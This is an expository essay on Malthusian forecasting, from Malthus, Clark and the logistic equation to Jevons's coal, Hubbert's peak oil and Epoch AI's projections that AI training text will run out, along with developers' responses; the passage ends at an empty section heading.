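# Malthusian reasoning in forecasts of doom

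## Malthus's argument and the idea of carrying capacity

Malthusian reasoning holds that when something grows faster than what it depends on, a shortage must eventually end the growth. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman who later became a professor of political economy. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that human numbers always press against the supply of food, and that misery keeps the two in line. Later writers, the neo-Malthusians, applied the same logic to resources, pollution and world population, and many of them, unlike Malthus, gave dates for the crises they predicted.

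Economists turned the Essay into a theory of pre-industrial living standards. Ecologists built on it to arrive at the idea of carrying capacity, the largest population an environment can support indefinitely, written K. Most forecasts in this tradition combine a guess at K, or something like it, with a guess about how fast people are approaching it.

### The Essay of 1798

Malthus was answering the English political philosopher William Godwin and the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who had each argued that reason would go on improving society indefinitely. He began from the postulates that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is now.

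He then argued that population, if unchecked, grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food can at best grow arithmetically, by the same amount in each period. His evidence about population came from the United States, where land was plentiful, people married early, and the population had doubled in 25 years. He had no comparable evidence about food. He allowed that Britain might double its produce in 25 years but thought it absurd to expect a second doubling in the next 25. He instead assumed, generously in his view, that every 25 years farmers could add as much food as Britain then produced.

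| Years elapsed | Population | Food | People per unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 51 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 13 | 315 |

Malthus put Britain's population at seven million. If it doubled every 25 years while food production grew in each period by enough to feed another seven million, Britain would have 112 million people after a century and food for 35 million. On the same assumptions, the ratio of world population to food would be 512 to 10 after 225 years.

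Malthus did not expect the population to reach that 512. Nobody can live on a fiftieth of a ration, so something must hold the population down long before then, and the calculation only shows how strong that force must be. He named two kinds of check. The preventive check lowers births, because people who foresee that they cannot feed a family put off marriage. The positive check raises deaths, through hunger, disease and the loss of poor people's children. In 1798 he thought that nearly all of these checks amounted to misery or vice, since he doubted that men who married late would stay chaste. The second edition, in 1803, added "moral restraint", meaning late marriage with chastity. That was a large concession, because if people can choose restraint, misery is no longer inevitable.

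He also described the cycle this pressure produces. When the population grows but the harvest does not, labourers outnumber the available work, so wages fall while food prices rise. Fewer people marry, and the population stops growing. Cheap labour meanwhile encourages farmers to break up new land and manure the old land more heavily, until there is as much food per person as before. Labourers become a little more comfortable, more of them marry, and the cycle repeats. Condorcet had admitted that population might outgrow the food supply in some distant age. Malthus answered that that time had arrived long ago, and that periodic misery of this kind had occurred throughout recorded history.

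### Why a better harvest ends in more people

The economic historian Gregory Clark gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He starts by assuming that births rise with material living standards, deaths fall with them, and living standards fall as the population grows.

The argument depends most on the last of these, which follows from diminishing returns. If land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Clark illustrates this with a peasant who has fifty acres. Alone, he can only let cattle or sheep wander over the land. With one more worker he can keep milk cows, with several more he can grow grain, and with many he can garden all of it by hand. Output rises at each step, but output per person falls. Around 1800 an acre could support a family in coastal China,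 while England had nearly twenty acres for each farm worker.

In this model, subsistence is the income at which births equal deaths. When income is above that level, the population grows, which lowers income; when income is below it, the population shrinks and income recovers. The subsistence level depends on the customs that govern births and the conditions that govern deaths, not on technology.

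Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English wages from 1250 to 1870, write the link between population and wages in one line:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters in production. Setting W equal to the subsistence wage w* and solving for L gives the population at which the economy comes to rest:

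L* = Z · [(1 − α) · A / w*]^(1/α)

If α is one half and a better plough permanently raises the harvest from the same land and labour by 10%, wages rise by 10% at once. More children are then born and fewer people die, so the population grows, and each addition lowers the wage a little. Growth stops when the population is 21% larger, because the extra crowding then exactly cancels the gain from the plough. The country now grows 21% more food but has 21% more people, each as poor as before. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output and living standards return to subsistence.

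The model has perverse consequences, which Clark accepts. Anything that raises the death rate at a given income, such as war or bad sanitation, makes the survivors richer, while peace, cleanliness and public relief after a bad harvest make people poorer. Late marriage is the one change that makes people both richer and longer-lived. In a population of stable size, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate, so a pre-industrial society with the birth rate of modern Niger, 55 per thousand a year, would have had a life expectancy of about 18 years.

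Subsistence, in Malthus's argument, is the income at which a population holds steady. People often confuse it with starvation, but it can be much higher. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition its workers were at subsistence both times. Yet Clark puts an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage at the equivalent of eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept a labourer alive and fit for work.

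### The logistic equation and overshoot

Ecologists apply the same reasoning to animals. They usually skip the step through income and let births and deaths depend directly on crowding. The simplest equation of this type is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), N is the size of the population, dN/dt is how fast it is changing, r is its growth rate when food is abundant, and K is the carrying capacity. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows geometrically, as Malthus supposed. The bracket shrinks as N rises. Growth in absolute numbers is fastest when N is half of K, then slows, and stops at K. If N starts above K, the bracket is negative and the population falls. A population that starts small follows an S-shaped curve over time and levels off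 at K without passing it.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) credits the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed with introducing carrying capacity in 1920, when they extended Verhulst's equation. The resting population L* in the wage model is the carrying capacity for a given technology.

A smooth landing depends on the brake acting at once, and in nature it rarely does. Grazing animals eat this year's pasture and feel the damage some years later; a child born in a good decade needs an adult's ration in a worse one. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put a delay of length τ into the equation, so that growth at time t depends on how crowded things were at the earlier time t − τ:

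dN/dt = rN(t) · [1 − N(t − τ)/K]

Suppose the population has just reached K, and that τ years earlier it stood at 60% of K. It is then still growing at 40% of its full rate, and it keeps growing for another τ years, until the population τ years earlier also equals K. Then it falls, and because of the same lag it can keep falling after it drops below K. The size and persistence of these swings depend on the product of r and τ. Below about 0.37, the population rises to K without overshooting. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots and then settles at K in shrinking swings. Above 1.57, the swings never die out.

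Hutchinson's equation holds K constant, which is its main weakness as a model of disaster. A population can live above a sustainable level only by drawing down a stock, such as soil or stored food. Overshoot means growing past the sustainable level in this way and then declining. If the stock recovers slowly or not at all, K itself drops, and the population falls towards a lower limit than the one it exceeded.

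K can also rise, and for humans it has. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen proposed in 1995 that K changes with population, so that each additional person adds an amount c to it. He named the equation after Condorcet, Malthus's opponent. As Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues explain, the outcome depends on c. If each additional person adds capacity for exactly one person, the gap between population and ceiling stays constant and growth is exponential. If each adds less, the gap closes and the population levels off. If each adds more, the gap widens and growth is faster than exponential, as in the 1960 "doomsday equation". Cohen supposed that c falls as the population rises, so the same species could go from explosive growth to a plateau. In this model, the dispute between Malthus and Condorcet becomes a question of how much capacity an extra person adds, which one can at least try to measure.

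### The world before 1800

On the broadest measure, long-run population growth, Malthus looks right that something was holding numbers down. A woman can bear twelve or more children, yet Clark calculates that before 1800 an average of only 2.005 per woman survived to adulthood. England's population grew only from about 5.8 million in 1300 to 8.7 million in 1800.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries across the years 1 to 1500 to test whether better technology raised population rather than income per person. Dense populations may invent more, which would have made a plain comparison misleading, so they relied on differences in land and technology that population density had not caused. More productive land and better technology went with much denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person, as the Malthusian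 trap implies.

The data behind that result are shaky, however. According to the Long Now Foundation, Galor's work relies heavily on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane considers wrong. Many of the atlas's entries are little better than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their impression of its economy, so a correlation between productive economies and large populations may partly reflect how they made the atlas.

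England has much better records. Between 1300 and 1450 plague cut the population in half, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity did not grow at all between 1250 and 1600, then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800. They assume that employers paid workers the value of what the last worker hired added to output, which they admit is a strong assumption for medieval England. The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson suggests that wages may have risen simply because plague improved the survivors' bargaining position against landlords.

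*The Malthus delusion* (Persson, 2008), a review of Clark's book, is the fiercest of the objections. Persson points out that Clark's own English data show no significant response of births to income, and that deaths, if anything, move in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. Land cannot always have been the constraint either, since the world held some 8 million people when farming began. Persson also cites estimates that put income per head in the Roman Empire at two to five times a bare minimum, and in England in 1688 at about three and a half times. Clark had dismissed such long-run income figures because they did not fit the logic of the model, and Persson is surely right that the model should be tested against the figures instead.

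The income figures weaken Clark's argument less than Persson thinks, because Clark never claimed that subsistence meant the bare minimum. Persson's objection about technology is more serious. He and the economist Peter Skott had built a model with Malthusian births and diminishing returns, but in which technology improves slowly and continually instead of in isolated jumps. Income then settles permanently above the level at which population is stationary, and population grows just fast enough to offset the gains in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues find that in England a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. If α is one half, productivity growth of 2% per decade needs population growth of 4% per decade to offset it, and people would have to be roughly twice as rich as at subsistence for population to grow that quickly. The strict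 trap therefore seems to be a special case that fits England before 1600 but fits it rather badly afterwards.

The other problem with Malthus's argument is that populations adjust slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that, before the Industrial Revolution, a population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux builds his case against Malthus on this slowness in a post on his blog ACOUP, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He grants that Malthus's conclusion follows if the premises hold and history runs long enough, but farming is young and reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago. New land, crops, tools and trade kept creating what he calls "headroom" for population growth, on balance somewhat faster than populations could fill it. Plagues interrupted the growth, but trade routes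 and crowded cities did more to cause them than hunger did.

Devereaux also points out that living standards depend on more than grain. Two peasants may each eat 3,000 calories a day, but one may have a plastered house with a tiled roof, good pottery and water from an aqueduct, while the other has a thatched hut and no pottery. An economist who measures living standards in wheat would call them equally well off. Still, Devereaux accepts that crowding pushed wages down in many places. He objects mainly to people who treat the Malthusian trap as a law that makes good and bad government equivalent.

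### The escape

There had been short bursts of prosperity before growth took off in Britain around 1800. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, calls them "efflorescences" and says that war, epidemics and natural disasters undid each one within a few generations. The British growth did not stop, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel economics prize for work on why. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), one invention leads to the next only when people have scientific explanations of why things work and society is open to new ideas.

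Malthus could hardly have known this, since Clark notes that real wages in England did not rise between 1770 and 1817 and that sustained gains began only in the 1820s. Productivity growth did speed up, to about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the change to a fall in α. It fell because steam power meant that energy no longer had to come from the land, as it had with firewood and animal feed. In the wage equation, doubling the population cuts wages by 29% when α is one half and by 7% when α is one tenth.

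The 225 years in Malthus's calculation ended in 2023. The world then had about 8 billion people, up from Clark's figure of 770 million in 1800, so the population had grown about tenfold rather than by the factor of 512 in the calculation. Devereaux reckons that farmers can already grow enough food for 10.5 billion people, nearly fourteen times the number alive in 1800, whereas Malthus thought a tenfold increase in food was a generous assumption.

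Economists have a standard reply to the claim that a fixed resource must bring growth to a halt. As the resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less of it, producers a reason to look for more and to work poorer deposits, and inventors a reason to find alternatives. Substitution means replacing a scarce input with another input, a new source or a better method, usually after its price has gone up. Julian Simon, the economist most closely associated with this reply, held that human ingenuity was the most important resource. The argument is a good one, and the history of coal replacing firewood supports it. But nobody pays a price for using up something that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb smoke, so the incentive to conserve or replace it is missing. Even a high price cannot guarantee that a substitute exists or that someone will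 find it in time.

A different objection, based on population, probably does more damage to Malthus's argument. The demographic transition is the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths fall first while births stay high, so the population grows very fast. Then births fall too, and growth slows. Malthus was writing in Britain during the early, fast stage, and assumed it was normal for humanity. Devereaux says that basically every society has gone through the transition as it grew richer and better educated, often faster if it became rich late, and that forecasters expect world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion. If so, the Malthusian trap's assumption that births rise with living standards stops being true at some point as a society gets richer. Persson asks why anyone expected otherwise, since a household with money to spare can spend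 it on the children it already has.

### Poverty, collapse and extinction

Readers of Malthusian forecasts often confuse three outcomes: lasting poverty, collapse and extinction. Malthus forecast lasting poverty, in which labourers live near subsistence and famine and disease recur, but society continues. Collapse is a steep fall in population or living standards, which overshoot can cause. A collapse that kills a large share of humanity, say a tenth, but does not wipe it out is a global catastrophe. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a term philosophers use for either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

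Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the next. In the simple models, the mechanism that causes poverty also protects against extinction, because growth turns positive again when the population N falls below the carrying capacity K. When plague halved England's population, the survivors had more land each and earned higher wages, and the population recovered over the following centuries. To get from shortage to extinction, a forecaster has to add something that blocks the recovery, such as permanent damage that drives K close to zero, or a war over what is left. One might reasonably call a permanent Malthusian trap an existential catastrophe even though nobody went extinct, but that requires an argument that no later invention or fall in births would ever end it.

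A forecast can be checked only if it includes a claim that people on both sides could agree had come true or not, a deadline, and a probability. "Food will run short" can never be proved wrong if it has no deadline. When forecasters warn of famine without giving a probability, readers can't tell whether they thought it certain or merely worth worrying about, and can't score a series of such warnings against what happened.

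Malthus's Essay does poorly as a forecast. Its ratio of 512 to 10 between population and food describes what would happen if nothing checked population growth, and Malthus argued that something always does. He gave no probability, and he gave no future date because he thought population had always pressed on the food supply. The nearest thing to a checkable claim is the implication that ordinary workers' wages could never rise far above subsistence and stay there. British wages have done so since the 1820s. A Malthusian could still answer that two centuries is not long, since Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that by 1860 a shock to England's population would have taken several hundred years to fade even by half. Falling birth rates make that answer implausible, but the Essay gives no date that would rule it out.

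## Forecasts of running out: coal, oil and AI training text

Forecasts that a resource will run out usually include a date, unlike Malthus's Essay. The forecaster estimates the stock, assumes that use will keep growing at its recent rate, and calculates the year the stock will run out. The economist William Stanley Jevons did this for British coal in 1865. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert used a similar method for American oil in 1956. In 2022 Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, made the same kind of calculation as Jevons for the human writing used to train AI models.

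### The arithmetic of exhaustion

Let S be the stock, C the amount people use per year at present, and g the rate at which use grows. Over the next T years people use C(e^(gT) − 1)/g in total. The stock runs out when that total equals S, and solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gS/C) / g

If use stays constant, the stock lasts S/C years. If S/C is 100 but use grows by 3.5% a year, then gS/C is 3.5, the natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.504, and the stock lasts 1.504/0.035, or about 43 years. If geologists have badly underestimated the stock and there is really five times as much, it lasts 83 years at the same growth rate.

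| Growth in use per year | A "100-year supply" lasts | A "500-year supply" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 500 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 179 years |
| 2% | 55 years | 120 years |
| 3.5% | 43 years | 83 years |
| −1% | for ever | for ever |

The argument's strength is that steady exponential growth can use up even a plentiful resource surprisingly quickly. At 3.5% a year, use doubles every 20 years. If it has always grown at that rate, people use as much in each 20-year period as in all of history before it, so a discovery equal to everything ever used postpones exhaustion by 20 years.

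In the last row of the table, use falls by 1% a year, so all future use adds up to only 100 times this year's, and a 100-year supply never runs out. The weakness of the forecast is that its answer depends heavily on g, which the forecaster takes from the past, even though a rising price tends to lower g.

The stock, S, changes too. Oil companies count as reserves only the oil they have found and can extract profitably, so a higher price or a better drill adds to reserves without anyone finding a new field. BP's statistics put the world's proven oil reserves at about 680 billion barrels in 1980, enough for 30 years at that year's output. Over the next 40 years the world pumped roughly a trillion barrels, yet reserves in 2020 stood at about 1.7 trillion, more than 50 years' output. Some of the increase is doubtful, because several members of the exporters' cartel OPEC raised their stated reserves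 in the 1980s without announcing matching discoveries. But the world pumped more oil in those 40 years than the 1980 figure included, so that figure was still far too low as an estimate of how much oil was left.

### British coal

Coal powered Britain's factories, railways and ships. In an 1863 speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, the industrialist William Armstrong asked how long the supply would last. Jevons answered in *The Coal Question* (1865), which he wrote in three months, according to Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*.

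According to the blog Points of Inflection (2012), Jevons could estimate Britain's recoverable coal at about 85 billion tons and its yearly use at about 85 million tons, enough for a thousand years at a constant rate of use. But use had been growing at 3.5% a year for half a century, and if that growth continued, the coal would last only 102 years. Another blog, In It for the Gold (2008), gives 1961 as the year by which the total mined would exceed the reserves.

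Jevons thought Britain might have to "pay dear for fuel", but he did not expect the mines to be empty in 1961, or ever. He called them "literally inexhaustible" because nobody could get to the bottom of them. Miners take the shallow, easy seams first, so later coal comes from deeper down and costs more. Since British manufacturers relied on cheap coal to sell to the world, Jevons argued that dearer coal would end the country's growth and let nations with cheaper supplies take the lead. He expected output to be falling within a hundred years at most, and perhaps within a generation or two.

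Jevons's date of 1961 serves the same purpose in his argument as the ratio of 512 to 10 does in Malthus's, but many readers missed this. The preface to the third edition of Jevons's book criticizes the Royal Commissions appointed in 1866 and 1901 for treating his extrapolation as a prophecy and dismissing his argument because actual consumption had fallen short of it.

Actual output did fall short. The middle column below shows what Britain's output would have been if it had grown by 3.5% a year from 1861. The actual figures for 1875, 1889 and 1903 come from *Quotes, data and comments*, a set of notes on the book.

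| Year | Extrapolated output (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 84 | 84 |
| 1875 | 135 | 133 |
| 1889 | 219 | 177 |
| 1903 | 355 | 230 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287 |
| 1961 | 2,600 | about 190 |

Jevons's extrapolation was almost exact for 14 years. Then growth slowed to about 2% a year, and output peaked in 1913, 48 years after the book came out. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) credits Jevons with foreseeing the industry's fate, which seems fair. He was also right that the United States would take the lead. It mined about 14 million tons a year when he was writing and 319 million in 1903, when Britain mined 230 million.

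Jevons overestimated the harm to Britain. The First World War cut British mines off from foreign customers, many of whom found other suppliers. Ships changed from coal to oil, and furnaces and power stations got more work out of each ton. After the Second World War, oil and then North Sea gas replaced coal in trains, factories and homes. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Output averaged about 200 million tons a year over the century to 1961, or 20 billion tons in all, about a quarter of the 85 billion. British income per head roughly tripled over the same century.

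Jevons had considered substitutes for coal and rejected them. He thought petroleum was better for many purposes but far more limited in supply. He also denied that using coal more efficiently would help. When an engine does the same work with less coal, steam power gets cheaper and people find more uses for it, so total coal use can rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If he was right, more efficient engines will not bring g down, and only a different fuel will. Britain did more or less switch to a different fuel, one that he had ruled out.

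### American oil

Output from an oil region rises, peaks and then falls over decades, whereas in the exhaustion formula, use grows until the day the stock runs out. This happens because companies drill the big, easy fields first, and output from each field declines as its pressure drops. Hubbert, who worked for Shell, based his forecast on this rise and fall in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), a paper he presented to the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio.

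Hubbert plotted American oil output per year up to 1956 and continued the line as a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is the total amount of oil the country will ever produce, so past output and an estimate of that total leave little freedom in drawing the rest. He used two estimates of the total, 150 billion and 200 billion barrels, which put the peak in about 1965 and about 1970 respectively. Raising the estimate by a third therefore delayed the predicted peak by only about five years, for much the same reason that a larger stock of coal adds little time.

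Hubbert later found a way to do without the guess about the total, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* explains. The usual form of the method takes Q as all the oil pumped so far and U as the total that companies will ever pump, and assumes that Q follows the logistic equation, with U in place of the carrying capacity K:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Here dQ/dt is the current year's output, and it is highest when Q is half of U. Dividing both sides by Q gives

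(output this year) / Q = r(1 − Q/U)

which is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero when Q equals U. A forecaster can plot the left side against Q for every past year, lay a ruler through the points and read the total off the axis. This works only as long as the points stay on the line, and nothing in the geology guarantees that they will.

American oil output peaked in November 1970, at 10 million barrels a day, which made Hubbert famous. His success was real, but slightly less exact than it first appears. The blog Crash Watcher (2010) points out that his main prediction was 1965 and that 1970 was a secondary one. He had also put the peak at 3 billion barrels a year, and sources give the actual figure for 1970 as between 3.2 and 3.5 billion. His opponents did far worse. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* recounts that the US Geological Survey under Vincent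 McKelvey had put the country's oil resources as high as 590 billion barrels, enough to last beyond the end of the century. The Carter administration dismissed McKelvey in 1977.

The curve held up well for almost four decades. Alaskan oil interrupted the decline for a few years, but by 2008 American output was about 5 million barrels a day, half the 1970 rate. Companies then learned to combine drilling sideways through layers of shale with pumping in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. This released oil that nobody had been able to produce at a profit. High oil prices paid for the experiments. Annual output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. The country has now pumped well over the 200 billion barrels that Hubbert's higher curve assumed it would ever produce.

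Hubbert's defenders reply that he never made an unconditional forecast. AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American petroleum geologists' association, says that journalists coined the phrase "we're running out of oil", and that Hubbert's forecast assumed current technology and a given total of recoverable oil. This is true, and fair to Hubbert. But his defenders thereby concede most of what critics object to, because the interesting question in 1956 was what oil companies would be able to do by 2000 or 2020, and his method cannot answer it.

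### The world peak and a bet on the price

Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak in about 2000. Others adopted his method, and forecasts of a peak around that time became common. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)* describes one team that made nine annual forecasts, starting in 1996, by adding up separate forecasts for each producing country. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected a peak within about ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's, predicted that it would fall on Thanksgiving Day 2005.

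World oil supply rose from about 77 million barrels a day in 2000 to about 103 million in 2024. The forecast was fairly good as geology, since output of conventional crude oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, stopped growing in the late 2000s. The later increase came from shale, Canadian oil sands and liquids separated from natural gas. But the forecasters had warned of a crisis, and petrol from these other sources serves motorists just as well.

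Forecasts of this sort rarely come with a probability, and one did only because a journalist asked for a bet. Matthew Simmons, who ran a Houston investment bank specialising in energy, had written a book arguing that Saudi Arabia's oilfields were in worse condition than the world believed. In August 2005, with oil at about $65 a barrel, he said the price would more than triple in five years. John Tierney, a New York Times columnist, telephoned him to ask for a bet. According to Tierney's column, reprinted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2010), Simmons eagerly offered $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Rita Simon took half of Tierney's side. Her late husband, Julian Simon, had won a similar bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

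The stakes were even, Econlib noted, so Simmons presumably thought $200 at least as likely as not. He seemed to have a chance when the price touched $147 in July 2008, but then the financial crisis cut demand. According to Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet*, the average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars, and Simmons lost by a factor of almost three. He had died in August 2010.

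The price of oil in a single year proves little about geology. After the bet, Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet* (2011) objected that people like Julian Simon take stable demand and ready substitutes for granted. The result gives that objection some support, since the real price rose by about 9% in five years, while Simon usually predicted that real prices would hold steady or fall.

Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* argued when the bet was new that it showed little about Simmons's conviction, because $5,000 was a small sum for a rich banker and anyone sure of $200 oil could have bet many millions in the futures market. If traders expected a shortage, they would buy oil now to sell later, and the price would rise at once, an idea that goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling. A low futures price is therefore evidence that people with money at stake do not expect a shortage, though they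 can be wrong too.

### Running out and being cut off

Oil can also become scarce even when there is plenty in the ground. The Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, carried 20 million barrels a day until early 2026, about a fifth of the world's supply. The crisis there began in February after US and Israeli strikes on Iran (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says*, 2026), and ships were still struggling to get through in November. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing governments, calls it the largest energy supply shock in history and puts the loss so far at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas (J News Network, *IEA says Hormuz crisis is the largest energy supply shock in history*, 2026).

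That is about four weeks of world oil consumption, but depletion did not cause the loss, and producers can still pump nearly all of the missing oil later. Depletion slowly raises the cost of extracting each barrel over years, and no treaty or ceasefire brings that cost down. A forecaster who in 2020 had used Hubbert's curve to predict an oil crisis for 2026 would appear to have been right, even though the crisis had nothing to do with the curve.

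Depletion and blockades are not entirely separate, however. Falling output after 1970 made the United States rely more on imports, which partly explains why the 1973 Arab oil embargo hurt so much. Buyers also respond to both in much the same way, by looking for alternatives. In one International Energy Agency scenario, where shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stays risky for years, the need for oil from that route falls to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The agency does not present its scenarios as forecasts.

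### Text for training AI

The newest forecast of exhaustion concerns something that people do not dig up. Companies build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by training it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about 0.8 of an English word each on average. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind worked out how to get the most from a given amount of computing, and found that a model should have about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. So if D is the number of tokens and C the computing used, C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives

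D = √(20C/6)

Training with a hundred times the computing therefore requires ten times the text. Companies were multiplying their computing several times every year, while people were not writing much more than before.

In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that the stock of high-quality text would run out around 2024, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. They warned that their assumptions were unrealistic, in particular the assumption that nobody would find ways to learn more from less data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040 at only about 20%.

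In 2024 Epoch AI revised *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) and changed its forecast of when the text would run out. It estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, for a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times, though less each time. After both adjustments, Epoch AI put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

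Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource, Fortune (2024) reported. The comparison is misleading in one respect. Training does not destroy text, so a company can use the same page for its next model, and use does not add up from year to year as it does with coal. The limit comes when a single training run needs as much text as there is. The sum is therefore even simpler:

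T = ln(300/10) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

which gives 2028, the group's central estimate. Their 80% range ran from 2026 to 2032. The date would come sooner if companies gave small models extra text to make them cheaper to run, as many do.

The amount of text used in training grows 2.4 times a year, so fast that the size of the stock hardly affects when it runs out. Five times as much text would delay that date by 1.8 years. The group estimates that also using every private message and social media post, if that were legal, would delay it by about a year and a half. Between 2022 and 2024 the group learned that well-filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked books and papers, which raised its estimate of good text fivefold. It also learned that training on the same text repeatedly works, which raised the estimate another two to five times. Together these changes increased the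 stock 10 to 25 times and moved the date by about four years.

### What developers did about it

By the end of 2024 people in the industry were talking as if training text had already run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk soon claimed that AI had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites both remarks and disputes them. Yu and Xiong (2026) write in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* that the main limit on the most advanced developers is now shifting from computing to text. They estimate that the next generation of models would ideally train on ten times more text than anyone has.

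One response has been to generate more text. Developers use a model to rewrite existing web pages in cleaner prose or turn them into questions and answers, then train the next model on both the originals and the rewritten versions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions a project that rephrased two trillion tokens this way. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens and for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion.

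Rewriting a page adds no facts to it, so it is reasonable to doubt that it helps. Training on rewritten text also risks what researchers call model collapse: when models train on the unfiltered output of other models, generation after generation, the rarer kinds of writing disappear and the text becomes bland and alike. Yu and Xiong tested whether careful rewriting avoids this. They trained three small models on a tenth of the ideal amount of text and used a second model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing what the model being trained had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as simply repeating the originals, and for the two larger models it beat training on fresh human text. They concluded that developers had underused the stock of text. The models had at most two billion parameters, though, so the finding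 may not carry over to the largest systems.

Developers went further in *It's All Training* (2026), which describes training text written entirely by models, starting from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk") that other AI companies were ordering up to a million second-hand books at a time, and that some booksellers' sales had risen fivefold in months.

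The biggest change was to rely less on text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems or pieces of code, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. The model's own attempts serve as the data, so a company can produce more data by using more computing power. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training done after the text stage. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data would not.

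The latest assessment is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It argues that limited text made AI progress slower in 2025 than it would have been with more of the internet to train on, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept overall progress at its previous pace. Forethought expects the shortage to return in a different form. So far developers have improved their data by drawing on human skill, for instance by paying bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people at a task, people will no longer be able to supply such examples, and AI will have to construct them, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. This forecast concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, and there is much less evidence for it than for the claims about 2025.

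### Right about the stock, wrong about the response

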